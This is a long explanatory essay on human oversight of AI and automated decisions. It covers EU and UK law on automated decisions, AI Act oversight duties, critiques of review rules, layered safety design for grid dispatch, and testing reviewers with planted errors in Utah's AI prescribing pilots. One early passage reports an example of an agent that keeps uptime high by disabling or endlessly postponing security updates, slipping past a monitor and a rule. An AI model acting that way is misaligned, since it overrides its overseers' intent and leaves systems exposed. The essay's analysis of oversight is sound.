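Shutting down is safe only if the process stops. A nuclear reactor that was producing 3,000 megawatts of heat still produces about 180 megawatts just after the control rods go in, and around 15 megawatts a day later, because radioactive material in the fuel keeps decaying. At Fukushima in March 2011, the operating reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, as designed. The tsunami then knocked out most of the power for cooling, and three cores melted.

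Some chemical reactions pose a similar problem because they produce heat and speed up as they get hotter. HSE says that losing a single service, such as cooling or stirring, can cause a runaway reaction, so cutting the power isn't a safe fallback. The protection system has to keep such services running or inject a chemical that stops the reaction, so it needs its own reliable supplies.

Other fallbacks are safe for the machine but harmful to people nearby. A robotaxi that stops at a dark intersection can keep a safe distance from other cars while blocking an ambulance. Its monitor may be working as specified, because nobody included blocking an ambulance in its definition of unsafe. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes existing safety filters for cars as focused on collisions, road boundaries and whether the next manoeuvre is possible. It proposes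 also checking whether a command leaves the vehicle able to complete its mission, stay out of restricted areas and keep within its remaining budget. These checks would add some missing limits, but engineers would still have to identify each one.

Such gaps matter more with a capable AI system because it may find them while doing its job. ASD's ACSC and its partners give the example of an agent that has to maximize a computer system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarts. A monitor that checked only uptime would detect no problem. The engineers could add a rule against disabling updates, but the agent might then postpone them indefinitely without breaking the rule.

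## What the law asks of human oversight

Lawmakers can require a plant to fit a shutdown valve, but nobody can build a similar device to stop an unfair loan refusal, so they mostly require human oversight for decisions about people. Their rules raise the questions of whether a person was involved enough that the decision was not purely automated, and whether the person overseeing the system could actually have intervened.

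### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that affect their legal position or have a similarly serious impact. One example the law gives is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The article allows exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A lender that qualifies can therefore let software refuse loans, as long as a person reviews the refusal afterwards if the applicant asks.

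In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made it harder to get around the word "solely" by simply having an employee click a button. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also pointed out that its clients made the lending decisions.

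If SCHUFA was right that it hadn't made a decision, nobody would have had to explain the refusal, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The German court that referred the case was worried about this gap, and had also found that a poor score led to a refusal "in almost all cases", according to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023). The CJEU ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, the law firm Michalsons reports. It also read Article 22 as a ban in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether national law allowed an exemption.

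An employee at the bank made the final decision, so under Baum and Laux's causal test there was a human in the loop. The CJEU looked instead at what determined the outcome. Its approach protects applicants better, but how far a system determines an outcome is a matter of degree, and the obvious measure, how often staff agree with the system, is misleading. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, notes that European and British guidance treats decisions as automated if staff agree too often. The earlier lender's improved model is wrong in 1 percent of cases, so a perfect underwriter would agree with it 99 percent of the time, and one who never opened a file would agree every time. Pressing underwriters to disagree more often would mostly make them overturn correct decisions. It would be more informative to check what they read, how long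 they took and whether they had the power to decide differently.

The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS) takes a stricter view in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), which explores good practice and doesn't interpret the law. It advises organisations to presume a system is automated if staff rely heavily on its recommendations. One of its examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, adopted in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say on whether to charge a suspect or offer rehabilitation, but frequently followed the rating. The EDPS also defines "meaningful" oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions. However carefully they read the files, the lender's underwriters would fail that test with the improved model, because they raised its error rate from 1 to about 1.6 percent.

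Britain has replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful has to consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Article 22B keeps tighter restrictions on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Organisations can otherwise automate significant decisions more freely than in the EU, but Article 22C requires them to inform people and to let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. "Meaningful" is a better test than "solely", but the articles leave much of its meaning open, and Article 22D allows ministers to define it further by regulation.

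### Whether the overseer could intervene

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act addresses the second question. It covers high-risk systems, and requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
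- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Article 26 separately requires the deployer, which is the organisation using the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

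The list covers most of what a reviewer needs to catch an error, but it doesn't mention how much time the reviewer should have. A stop button meets the wording even if the overseer has only a second to press it, although a court could still find such oversight ineffective. The last item also depends on the system having a safe state to halt in, which not every chemical reaction or car in traffic has.

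These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They will now start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in credit assessment and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. AI built into regulated products such as medical devices has until August 2, 2028. The amendment also moved machinery to a sectoral approach, which matters for AI in industrial plant. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that this move was meant to avoid overlap between the AI Act and the machinery regulation.

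Meeting Article 14 won't necessarily satisfy Article 22. A bank could buy a well-designed system, train its staff and give them full authority to overrule it, and the staff might still follow the score almost every time. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the decision could then count as automated under the SCHUFA ruling.

### Can anyone enforce a duty about automation bias?

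Article 14 appears to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and automation bias is the only one it names. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that it puts the duty on the provider, although the bias arises in the deployer's workplace. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls the workload, the training and the choice of overseer, which also affect how readily people defer to a machine. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the duty through Article 26, though the text doesn't explicitly state this.

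Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider cannot comply with Article 14 just by adding a paragraph about automation bias to the manual, because the article requires oversight to be effective. The evidence supports them, since faulty advice misled the physicians in the 2025 ChatGPT trial even though they had taken a course on using such models.

Proving a breach would be difficult. If an underwriter approves one wrong refusal, the cause could be automation bias, but it could also be a missing payslip. Showing bias usually requires evidence from many decisions, and re-enacting the work as an experiment would be slow and expensive.

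A court would also need to know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system that invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, below the provider's 80 percent threshold for fairness. Inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal, so an overseer might reasonably conclude that the selection was fair. EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on such statistics. It would be hard to establish that an overseer who accepted the list was biased towards the machine.

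Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine what the overseers had been told and how long they spent on each decision. This would work in extreme cases, since it takes little expertise to interpret Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds per denial. It would work much less well when a reviewer spends five minutes on a file and then defers to the machine anyway.

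They also warn that singling out one bias could encourage providers to design systems that make people overrule the AI too often. The detection rate might rise, but so would the share of correct outputs that reviewers spoil. They propose that the technical standards under the AI Act refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on other biases. This would keep the duty up to date, but companies would have to interpret research that often conflicts.

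A provider can sometimes avoid Article 14 by assessing its own system as not high-risk. One ground is that the system isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may still over-rely on such a system, and the rule about automation bias would not apply to it.

### Rules for clinicians and insurers

In the United States, software that advises clinicians can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets several conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they have enough information to disagree and needn't rely primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026, expects developers to explain the software's inputs, logic and supporting evidence in terms clinicians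 can follow. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so an AI that reads mammograms is regulated as a device even if its developer explains it fully.

This test is more specific than "meaningful involvement", and it addresses lack of evidence, one of the main causes of missed errors. But it concerns what a clinician could review, and a busy clinician may not review anything. A language model can also give a clear and persuasive basis for a wrong recommendation. The test works best when the clinician can check the stated reasons against the patient's record.

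Some American states have instead specified who must make a decision. In California, since January 2025, only a physician or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Arizona's law, which took effect in July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review such denials individually and use independent medical judgement. Software can still approve claims without human review. This makes sense if the main concern is protecting patients, because a wrong denial may leave them without treatment, whereas the insurer bears the cost of a wrong approval.

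Arizona's wording would rule out signing denials in batches without opening the files, as former employees said happened at Cigna. But neither law sets a minimum time for each case, so a doctor who opens every file, glances at it and agrees with the software would be hard to distinguish from one who has thought about each case.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Green examined 41 laws, proposals and policy documents that call for human oversight of algorithms used by governments. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human input. He argues that all three approaches have a more basic problem than loose drafting, because they assume people can provide oversight that research suggests they can't provide reliably.

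Green argues that restricting solely automated decisions has little effect because a person already makes the final decision in most contested uses, such as sentencing and child welfare. Human discretion often makes decisions worse. In several parts of the United States, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged three times as many of its matches to be correct as actually were. The policies that call for meaningful human input don't define it, but they generally aim for overseers who can overrule the system, understand it and avoid depending on it. Green finds little evidence that being able to overrule or understand a system improves decisions, or that people can avoid depending on it.

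His other objection is that oversight rules make bad systems look acceptable. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence in the case because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because the score can't improve sentencing without changing some sentences, and there is no reason to use it if it may not change any. He thinks the court should have asked whether COMPAS was good enough to use at all.

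Green would make agencies justify an algorithm before they adopt it. They would first check whether the use is one that no safeguard could make acceptable, as he believes is true of police facial recognition. For other uses, the right division of work would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
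|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people | Only people |

In cases the table marks "mainly or only people", an algorithm could assist if rigorous research showed a benefit. Agencies that planned to combine people and an algorithm would have to test the combination, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use it, and keep monitoring it after launch. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's report. Green's model for this is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

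His criticism of the rules is convincing, but his view of what people can do is a little too bleak. The doctors who reviewed g-AMIE's notes were good at correcting misstated details, and plant operators usually respond correctly to a well-designed alarm. Green himself cites a study in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. People seem able to do some narrow, carefully designed oversight tasks well. Green's proposal would allow these cases because it requires evidence rather than banning oversight.

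The harder problem is the cost of repeating tests. A test shows how staff work with one version of a system, and developers now replace their models every few months. An agency would need a way to decide which updates require new tests, or it would be relying on evidence about a system it no longer uses.

### Who takes the blame

An ineffective overseer can still be useful to an organisation as someone to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared such people to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

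Green describes a case that fits this account well. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer, even though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The officers should have investigated further, but they hadn't chosen to buy the system.

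The Uber crash in Tempe is less clear-cut. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged the operator with negligent homicide, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had been streaming a television show and bore some of the blame, but the only criminal penalty fell on the person with the least control over how Uber designed and supervised its tests.

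Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, argue that the law should take account of how much the human could have changed the outcome. They distinguish between people who can only stop a system, those who make the final choice and those who work with it throughout. An underwriter who can only block a refusal, and can't offer a smaller loan, belongs in the first group. They think Article 22 and Article 14 only partly recognise such differences, which makes it easier to scapegoat the human.

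Under Britain's Senior Managers Regime, each financial firm names the senior individuals responsible for its main activities, and they must take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), a review for the FCA, considers how this will work as AI becomes more autonomous. It describes five roles for the human: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A consultant decides after the AI makes a recommendation, an approver authorises actions that the AI has prepared, and an observer monitors an AI that acts continuously within agreed limits.

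Mills finds that the regime works well for the first three roles. Oversight becomes harder when people only approve, and when they only observe, a firm will probably struggle to show that it had meaningful human control. None of the firms that responded wanted to change who is accountable, but they wanted clearer guidance on what counts as reasonable steps. Mills recommends that the FCA clarify this and develop a framework for authorising and identifying AI agents and holding someone accountable for them, though the FCA decides whether to do so.

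Holding a named senior manager accountable is a good answer to Elish's concern, because that person can hire more reviewers or refuse to deploy a system. It works less well when an outside company supplies the model and changes it without the manager's involvement. According to Mills, managers remain accountable even then. Unless they can get information from the supplier and switch the system off, they could become crumple zones themselves, blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.

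### What review offers besides accuracy

Defenders of human review can accept most of Green's evidence and still want a person involved, even one who is no more accurate than the machine on average. A person who is refused a loan may want to explain their circumstances to someone who can understand them and change the result. Green acknowledges research in which people found evaluation by an algorithm dehumanising, and the philosophical argument that justice in individual cases needs human judgement. A named reviewer also gives a court or regulator someone to question.

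The value of human oversight depends on the reviewer having real power. In 2020, England's exam regulator used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that the regulator had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was used. That kind of involvement doesn't make students' grades more accurate or give students a hearing.

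A right to contest decisions also takes much less staff time than having a person approve every one. Suppose a lender handles 10,000 applications and refuses 2,000. If 5 percent of the refused applicants object, spending an hour on each objection takes 100 hours, while spending ten minutes on every application would take almost 1,700. Each hearing can also bring in evidence the model lacked, such as proof that a debt belongs to someone with the same name, so the right may well improve accuracy in the contested cases. But the other 1,900 refusals are not reviewed. Green's objection is strongest here, because the right puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, and many of them don't know about it or can't afford to use it. A lender would still need to check a sample of the uncontested refusals.

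The other reply is that lawmakers could write testable duties. A rule could require the lender to report what share of known errors its underwriters catch, and to show that they correct more decisions than they make worse. HSE's guidance on process safety already does something similar by limiting how much risk reduction a company can claim for an operator's response to an alarm. Article 14 contains no such limit, and a single number would suit loan decisions less well than alarms, because people disagree about which refusals are wrong. A regulator would still learn more from even a rough measurement than from a statement that the staff are aware of automation bias.

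## Selecting, combining and testing the patterns

The usual advice for choosing a pattern of oversight is that higher stakes call for closer human involvement. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) turn this into a procedure in *AI and Human Oversight*. They rate a use of AI by how much weight the system's output carries and how bad a wrong decision would be. If both ratings are high, as with bank loans, they recommend "human-in-command", in which a person keeps the main authority and the AI only supports them. They recommend a human in the loop for medium risks and a human on the loop for lower ones, such as appointment scheduling.

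This works for loans, because an applicant can wait for a loan officer, but it fails for cars. Kandikatla and Radeljić would require human confirmation or strict human authority for safety-critical manoeuvres such as collision avoidance. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second detects a pedestrian 50 metres ahead. It can stop in 25 metres if it brakes at once. If it waits 2.72 seconds for a person to confirm (the average takeover time in the studies of drivers), it travels 54 metres and hits the pedestrian before it starts to brake.

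Kandikatla and Radeljić acknowledge that review causes delays in emergencies, but their risk matrix leaves out time. It does include whether anyone could detect an error before it causes harm. Errors that are hard to detect raise the risk rating and so bring in a human reviewer, even though the reviewer may be no better at detecting them. High stakes justify spending more on safeguards, but they don't determine which safeguard will work.

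### Five questions in order

The five properties of a decision are better posed as questions. The first, about speed, is whether a person can step in before the harm occurs. The answer depends on how long a slow person takes. If a person would be too late, neither approval nor monitoring can prevent the harm, and the protection has to come from a hard constraint set in advance.

The next step is to check whether at least part of what is unacceptable can be stated as a measurable limit. If it can, a hard constraint is worth adding even when people have time to review, because it applies to every case and lets reviewers concentrate on what it can't measure. If the harm happens too fast for a person to stop and nobody can state a limit that would prevent it, none of the patterns works. The organisation then has to restrict what the system may do, slow the decision down or not automate it.

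If people do have time, they also need evidence that the system didn't supply. Without it, approval mostly adds delay. The organisation should first either find a second source, such as the original payslip or a repeated blood test, or limit the system to cases where one exists.

The fourth question is whether there are enough reviewers for the number of cases. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which people with backgrounds in psychology or computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they looked for the AI's known weaknesses or concentrated on borderline marks. Some also liked to focus on answers that were easy and enjoyable to mark, which is a less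 reassuring way to choose. If reviewers can't check every case, even if only at busy times, the organisation should send them selected cases plus a random sample of the rest.

The last question is whether anyone can undo the result. If they can do so easily, the system can act by default while a person monitors it or reviews its decisions afterwards. When an action is irreversible, there is more reason to require approval beforehand. This question comes last because an action may need approval even when there isn't the time, evidence or staff to do it well. Designers can sometimes make an action reversible. For example, a bank that holds large payments for an hour before releasing them gives staff time to cancel them.

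### Four decisions compared

The table applies the questions to four decisions, on the assumption that every five minutes grid software proposes a new dispatch (how much power each station should produce).

| | Trading order | New prescription | Car at a dark junction | Change in power dispatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for a person to act | Often under a second | Usually hours or days | Seconds while crossing, longer while stopped | Minutes |
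| Measurable limits | Price, size, running totals | Permitted drugs, doses, interactions | Speed, distance to other traffic | Line capacity, reserve power |
| Independent evidence | The client's original order | Examination, health record | Little beyond the car's own cameras | Second forecast, neighbours' readings |
| Volume | Far too many to review | Manageable in a small pilot | Low, except in a blackout | 288 a day |
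| Can anyone undo it? | Usually, at a cost | Often, if someone notices in time | A wait, yes, but not a crash | Yes, until lines start to fail |
| Pattern favoured | Hard constraints | Human in the loop within hard limits, then sampling | Hard constraints, with remote advice | Human in the loop for large changes, hard constraints for all |

A system can need different oversight patterns at different points. A second person can take a minute to approve a fund's $10 million order, but there isn't time to do that for each of the 400 child orders that follow.

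At the dark junction, a remote agent watching the car's cameras has little information that the car doesn't, so having the agent confirm each crossing adds delay and is only a weak check on the car's decision. Waymo's newer approach lets staff mark a whole region as blacked out, which makes better use of what they know.

### Power dispatch in layers

The dispatch decision needs several safeguards, each with a plan for when it doesn't respond. The design below is an illustration with invented figures.

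| Layer | Who or what acts | If there is no response |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | An AI proposes new output levels every five minutes | Conventional dispatch software takes over |
| Limit check | A separate program rejects proposals that would overload a line or leave too little reserve | No proposal passes, and the current levels stay in force |
| Approval | An operator approves changes above 200 megawatts, or any that take the hour's total above 500 | A second operator gets the request after two minutes, and it lapses after four |
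| Veto | The operator has one minute to cancel a smaller change | The change goes ahead |
| Balancing | Conventional software adjusts some stations every few seconds | An alarm sounds, and operators phone the stations |
| Protection | Relays disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second | Backup relays disconnect a wider area slightly later |
| Review | Engineers check a random sample of the previous day's changes | Every change needs approval until they do |

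Suppose solar output is falling one evening, and the AI proposes raising a gas-fired power station's output by 300 megawatts. Two-thirds of that would flow along a line that is already carrying 850 megawatts and has a limit of 1,000. The limit check calculates a flow of 1,050 megawatts and rejects the proposal. The AI then proposes splitting the increase between that station and one elsewhere, which would bring the line to 950 megawatts. This proposal passes the limit check, but it goes to the operator because the total change is above 200 megawatts. The operator compares the AI's solar forecast with one from another supplier.

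If neither operator answers, the request lapses and the stations carry on as before. That is safe only for a while, because the shortfall keeps growing as the sun sets. If it grows by 300 megawatts every five minutes and the balancing software has 900 megawatts in reserve, the reserve runs out after 15 minutes. The design therefore needs one more rule that switches the grid to conventional dispatch software after two requests in a row lapse. This would happen after about nine minutes.

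The thresholds keep the approval work manageable. If each proposal takes three minutes to check, checking all 288 a day would take more than 14 hours. If only 20 a day are large enough to need approval, checking them takes one hour. Without the threshold on the hourly total, an AI could change output by 190 megawatts every five minutes, or 2,280 megawatts an hour, without approval.

The layers have to be independent, as in a chemical plant. If the AI and the limit check both read the line's flow from one stuck meter, both will accept the same dangerous proposal. Each layer also needs a heartbeat signal, like the one for a grid's alarm software.

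People can depend on each other in the same way. Gaube and colleagues offer a template for documenting who monitors what, what authority they have and how the monitoring tools might fail. When they applied it to a hiring system with two official overseers, they found a risk that each would leave the responsibility to the other. The template also requires separate entries for people who correct individual outputs, people who look for trends across many outputs and people who enforce regulations. In the dispatch design, the operator and the engineers fill the first two roles, but nobody fills the third. Someone outside the control room should be able to confirm that the engineers' review takes place and that nobody has raised the 200-megawatt threshold without permission.

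### Planted errors

A design alone doesn't show whether reviewers will catch errors. The most direct test is to plant some. Someone outside the review team adds cases with known mistakes to the queue, and separate software removes them after the reviewer has decided, so that no real applicant receives a planted refusal. The share of planted errors that reviewers correct is an estimate of the detection rate, *d*. Airport security uses the same method when it adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage.

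With *n* planted errors, the 95 percent margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*d*(1 − *d*)/*n*)

If reviewers catch 48 of 96 planted errors, their estimated catch rate is 50 percent with a margin of 10 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 40 and 60 percent. Halving the margin to five points takes four times as many errors, or 384. Even 96 is a lot for a small team. Twelve underwriters would see eight each, which is enough to judge the team but not any individual.

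Planting errors in more of the files would shorten the test but distort the result. If the underwriters read 200 files a day and one in 100 contains a planted error, the test takes 48 working days. With errors in one in five, it would take less than three days, but the underwriters would soon notice that errors had become common and would read more carefully than usual. The laboratory studies of automation bias have the same weakness.

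The errors also have to resemble the system's real ones, since invented mistakes may be easier to spot. Past errors that the organisation found by other means are a better source, though they leave out the kinds that nobody has found.

To measure how often reviewers spoil correct outputs, the rate *f* in the error formula, a test needs cases known to be correct. It needs many more of these than planted errors, which don't measure *f*. With the lender's improved model, review stopped helping once underwriters spoiled about 0.6 percent of correct recommendations. At that rate, they would spoil fewer than one of 96 correct cases on average, so a test of that size couldn't distinguish a useful team from a harmful one.

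### Drills, override rates and time per case

People who monitor a system need drills as well as planted errors, because they have limited time to act. A trading firm could run a faulty strategy on a copy of its trading system and time how long staff take to cancel the last order. A drill at Citigroup might have shown how hard it was to cancel a basket of orders. A control room could switch off the alarms in its simulator without warning and measure how long operators take to notice. A robotaxi company could send its remote agents as many simulated requests as they would receive during a blackout.

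The organisation should compare the slowest responses, including those on nights and weekends, with the time budget. It should also test the hard constraints. A firm can send an oversized order to its test system to confirm that the block works, just as a chemical plant tests a shutdown valve it may never need.

Most organisations already record the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change. It is easy to collect but ambiguous. If reviewers change 20 out of every 1,000 outputs, the system might have made 20 errors, all of which they caught, or 200 errors, of which they missed 180.

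The rate at which people disagree with an AI is more informative when compared with how often they disagree with each other. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which runs the state's AI pilots, expects companies to publish this comparison. A 9 percent disagreement rate with an AI is unremarkable if two doctors disagree with each other on 8 percent of cases, but it needs an explanation if they disagree on only 1 percent. The comparison doesn't establish who is right, so it works best alongside planted errors.

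Time per case is useful mainly for detecting reviews as brief as Cigna's. A long time is much weaker evidence of careful review, because the reviewer may have left the file open while doing something else. Reviewers could also easily meet a minimum time by waiting before they click. The organisation should look at the whole range of times, since an average of four minutes can hide hundreds of two-second approvals.

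### Utah's staged loosening

A system with a good record may need less oversight, and Utah is testing how to reduce it in stages. On October 5, 2026, the state began a one-year pilot that lets an AI app from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions. The app analyses photos of the patient's face and asks about their medical history. It offers only creams and other topical treatments, and refers severe cases to a doctor. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the AI can choose only from preapproved treatments. This limit is a hard constraint if software outside the model enforces it.

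*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of oversight by doctors. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, the AI issues prescriptions and a doctor reviews them all afterwards. After that, doctors review a weekly sample. Other accounts differ slightly. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) gives the limits in prescriptions instead of patients, and ASCO AI in Oncology describes the second stage as covering a further 500 patients.

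Acne is a sensible place to try this because patients can wait for approval, the list of treatments is short, and someone whose skin reacts badly to a cream can usually stop using it. Treating a spot that isn't acne would be a worse error, because it could delay the diagnosis of something serious.

If doctors find no serious AI errors in *n* independent cases, they can be 95 percent confident that the true rate of such errors is below about 3/*n*. This result, known as the rule of three, gives a limit of about 3 percent after 100 patients and 0.6 percent after 500. It holds because, if the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*.

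These limits still allow many errors. An error rate just under 3 percent would mean up to 12 wrong prescriptions among the next 400 patients, whose prescriptions go out before a doctor sees them. At 0.6 percent, a service with 10,000 patients could make 60 errors. If doctors find even one error in the first 100 cases, the upper limit rises from 3 to about 4.7 percent.

The rule needs a definition of error fixed in advance. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of its AI's recommendations in real cases. If they disagree with even 3 percent, the first 100 patients will produce about three disagreements, and someone must decide which of them count as errors. A company that decides this after seeing the cases can easily convince itself that none of them were errors.

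### When reviewers miss errors

The rule of three also assumes that the doctors notice every error. If they notice only a share *d* of errors, finding none limits the rate of errors they would notice to 3/*n*, so the limit on the rate of all errors rises to 3/(*n* × *d*).

| Share of errors that doctors notice | Upper limit after 100 patients | Upper limit after 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3% | 0.6% |
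| 50% | 6% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 15% | 3% |
| 0% | None | None |

A reviewer who approves everything will report a perfect record for any system, which then becomes the reason for removing the reviewer. This is the main weakness of staged loosening, and planted errors are the best protection against it. If doctors caught 48 of 96 planted errors, their true detection rate could be as low as 40 percent. A cautious regulator would use that figure, which raises the upper limit on the system's error rate after 500 patients from 0.6 to 1.5 percent.

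Even this treats all errors as equally easy to notice. If a photo doesn't show what is wrong with a patient's skin, a doctor reviewing the same photo will miss it too. Reviewing 5,000 such cases would be no better than reviewing 100. Examining some of the patients in person would supply the missing evidence.

The cases also have to be independent of each other and similar to later ones. Five refills for one patient provide less evidence than prescriptions for five patients. If few of the first 500 patients have dark skin, a clean record is weak evidence that the app assesses acne well on dark skin. The count should restart after a substantial update to the AI model.

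In the last stage, the number of prescriptions checked each week matters more than the percentage. Suppose doctors check 50 a week and notice every error in them. If 0.6 percent of prescriptions are wrong, they have about a 26 percent chance of finding an error each week, so finding the first one takes about a month on average. Sampling detects a sudden breakdown much sooner. If a faulty update pushes the error rate to 5 percent, the doctors have a 92 percent chance of finding an error in the first week.

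### Results from the renewal pilot

In Utah's earlier pilot, run by the company Doctronic since January 2026, an AI renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, for up to 90 days at a time. Doctors review its output for the first 250 patients, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). In the next phase, the company will check 10 percent of cases.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives figures for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the first doctor to review the recommendation agreed 91 percent of the time. In the other 9 percent, the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results, and a second doctor reviewed the case. Either the first or the second doctor supported renewal in 97 percent of cases. Doctors agreed with 69 percent of the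 cases the AI referred to a doctor and considered the other 31 percent of referrals overly cautious.

These results are encouraging, but the 97 percent figure is less impressive than it looks. The second doctor saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second opinion could only raise the approval rate. Having second doctors also check a random sample of approved renewals would show how often the first had missed something. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, and the number of cases was small. The state has begun an independent review.

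Access to other information was already in dispute. In its *Policy Memorandum* of May 6, 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy examined whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record. Without that record, the AI and the reviewing doctor may both depend on the patient's memory, and the patient may forget to mention a diagnosis or test result from another clinic.

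The office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported after about three months that neither the company nor the public had told the office of any serious safety incident. Disagreements between the AI and doctors ranged from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to trick the system, although hard stops prevent it from dispensing controlled substances without authorisation. Even if there are no serious errors among the 250 patients in the first phase, and doctors would have noticed any that occurred, the rule of three still allows for a serious error rate of up to about 1.2 percent.

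Some harms wouldn't appear in that count. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension. It warned that patients who keep renewing drugs without an assessment may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. Each renewal could match the existing prescription even though the patient needed a different drug. To find this harm, the state would have to follow patients over time and compare them with similar patients who see a doctor for renewals.

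The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) refused to suspend the pilot because a doctor was still reviewing every refill decision. That is a reasonable defence of the first phase, but it won't apply once the company checks only one case in ten. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objected in May that such pilots make human review "episodic rather than continuous". The later phases are meant to reduce review, so the objection is strongest if the state can't show what doctors were catching before it reduced their role. If 1 percent of 1,000 renewals are wrong, a 10 percent sample will contain about one of the ten errors. As another check, pharmacists can refer any renewal to a Doctronic doctor.

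Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company can respond to the overly cautious referrals by tuning the system to approve more renewals. This would spare some patients an unnecessary wait, but it would also move the least certain cases into the group that gets the least review. The results so far come from the more cautious version. According to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*, the state office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and is in no hurry to reduce it. If Doctronic does retune the AI, each renewal that the old version would have referred to a doctor should again require a doctor's approval until there are results for those cases.

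Utah expects companies to publish the date of each phase change and the benchmark results that triggered it, which makes it harder to loosen oversight just because a deadline has arrived. The same benchmarks could trigger a return to closer review. For Nolla, one serious error in a weekly sample could bring back daily review of every prescription, and a second could bring back approval in advance. The company would need to keep enough doctors available for this, even after months when they had little to do.
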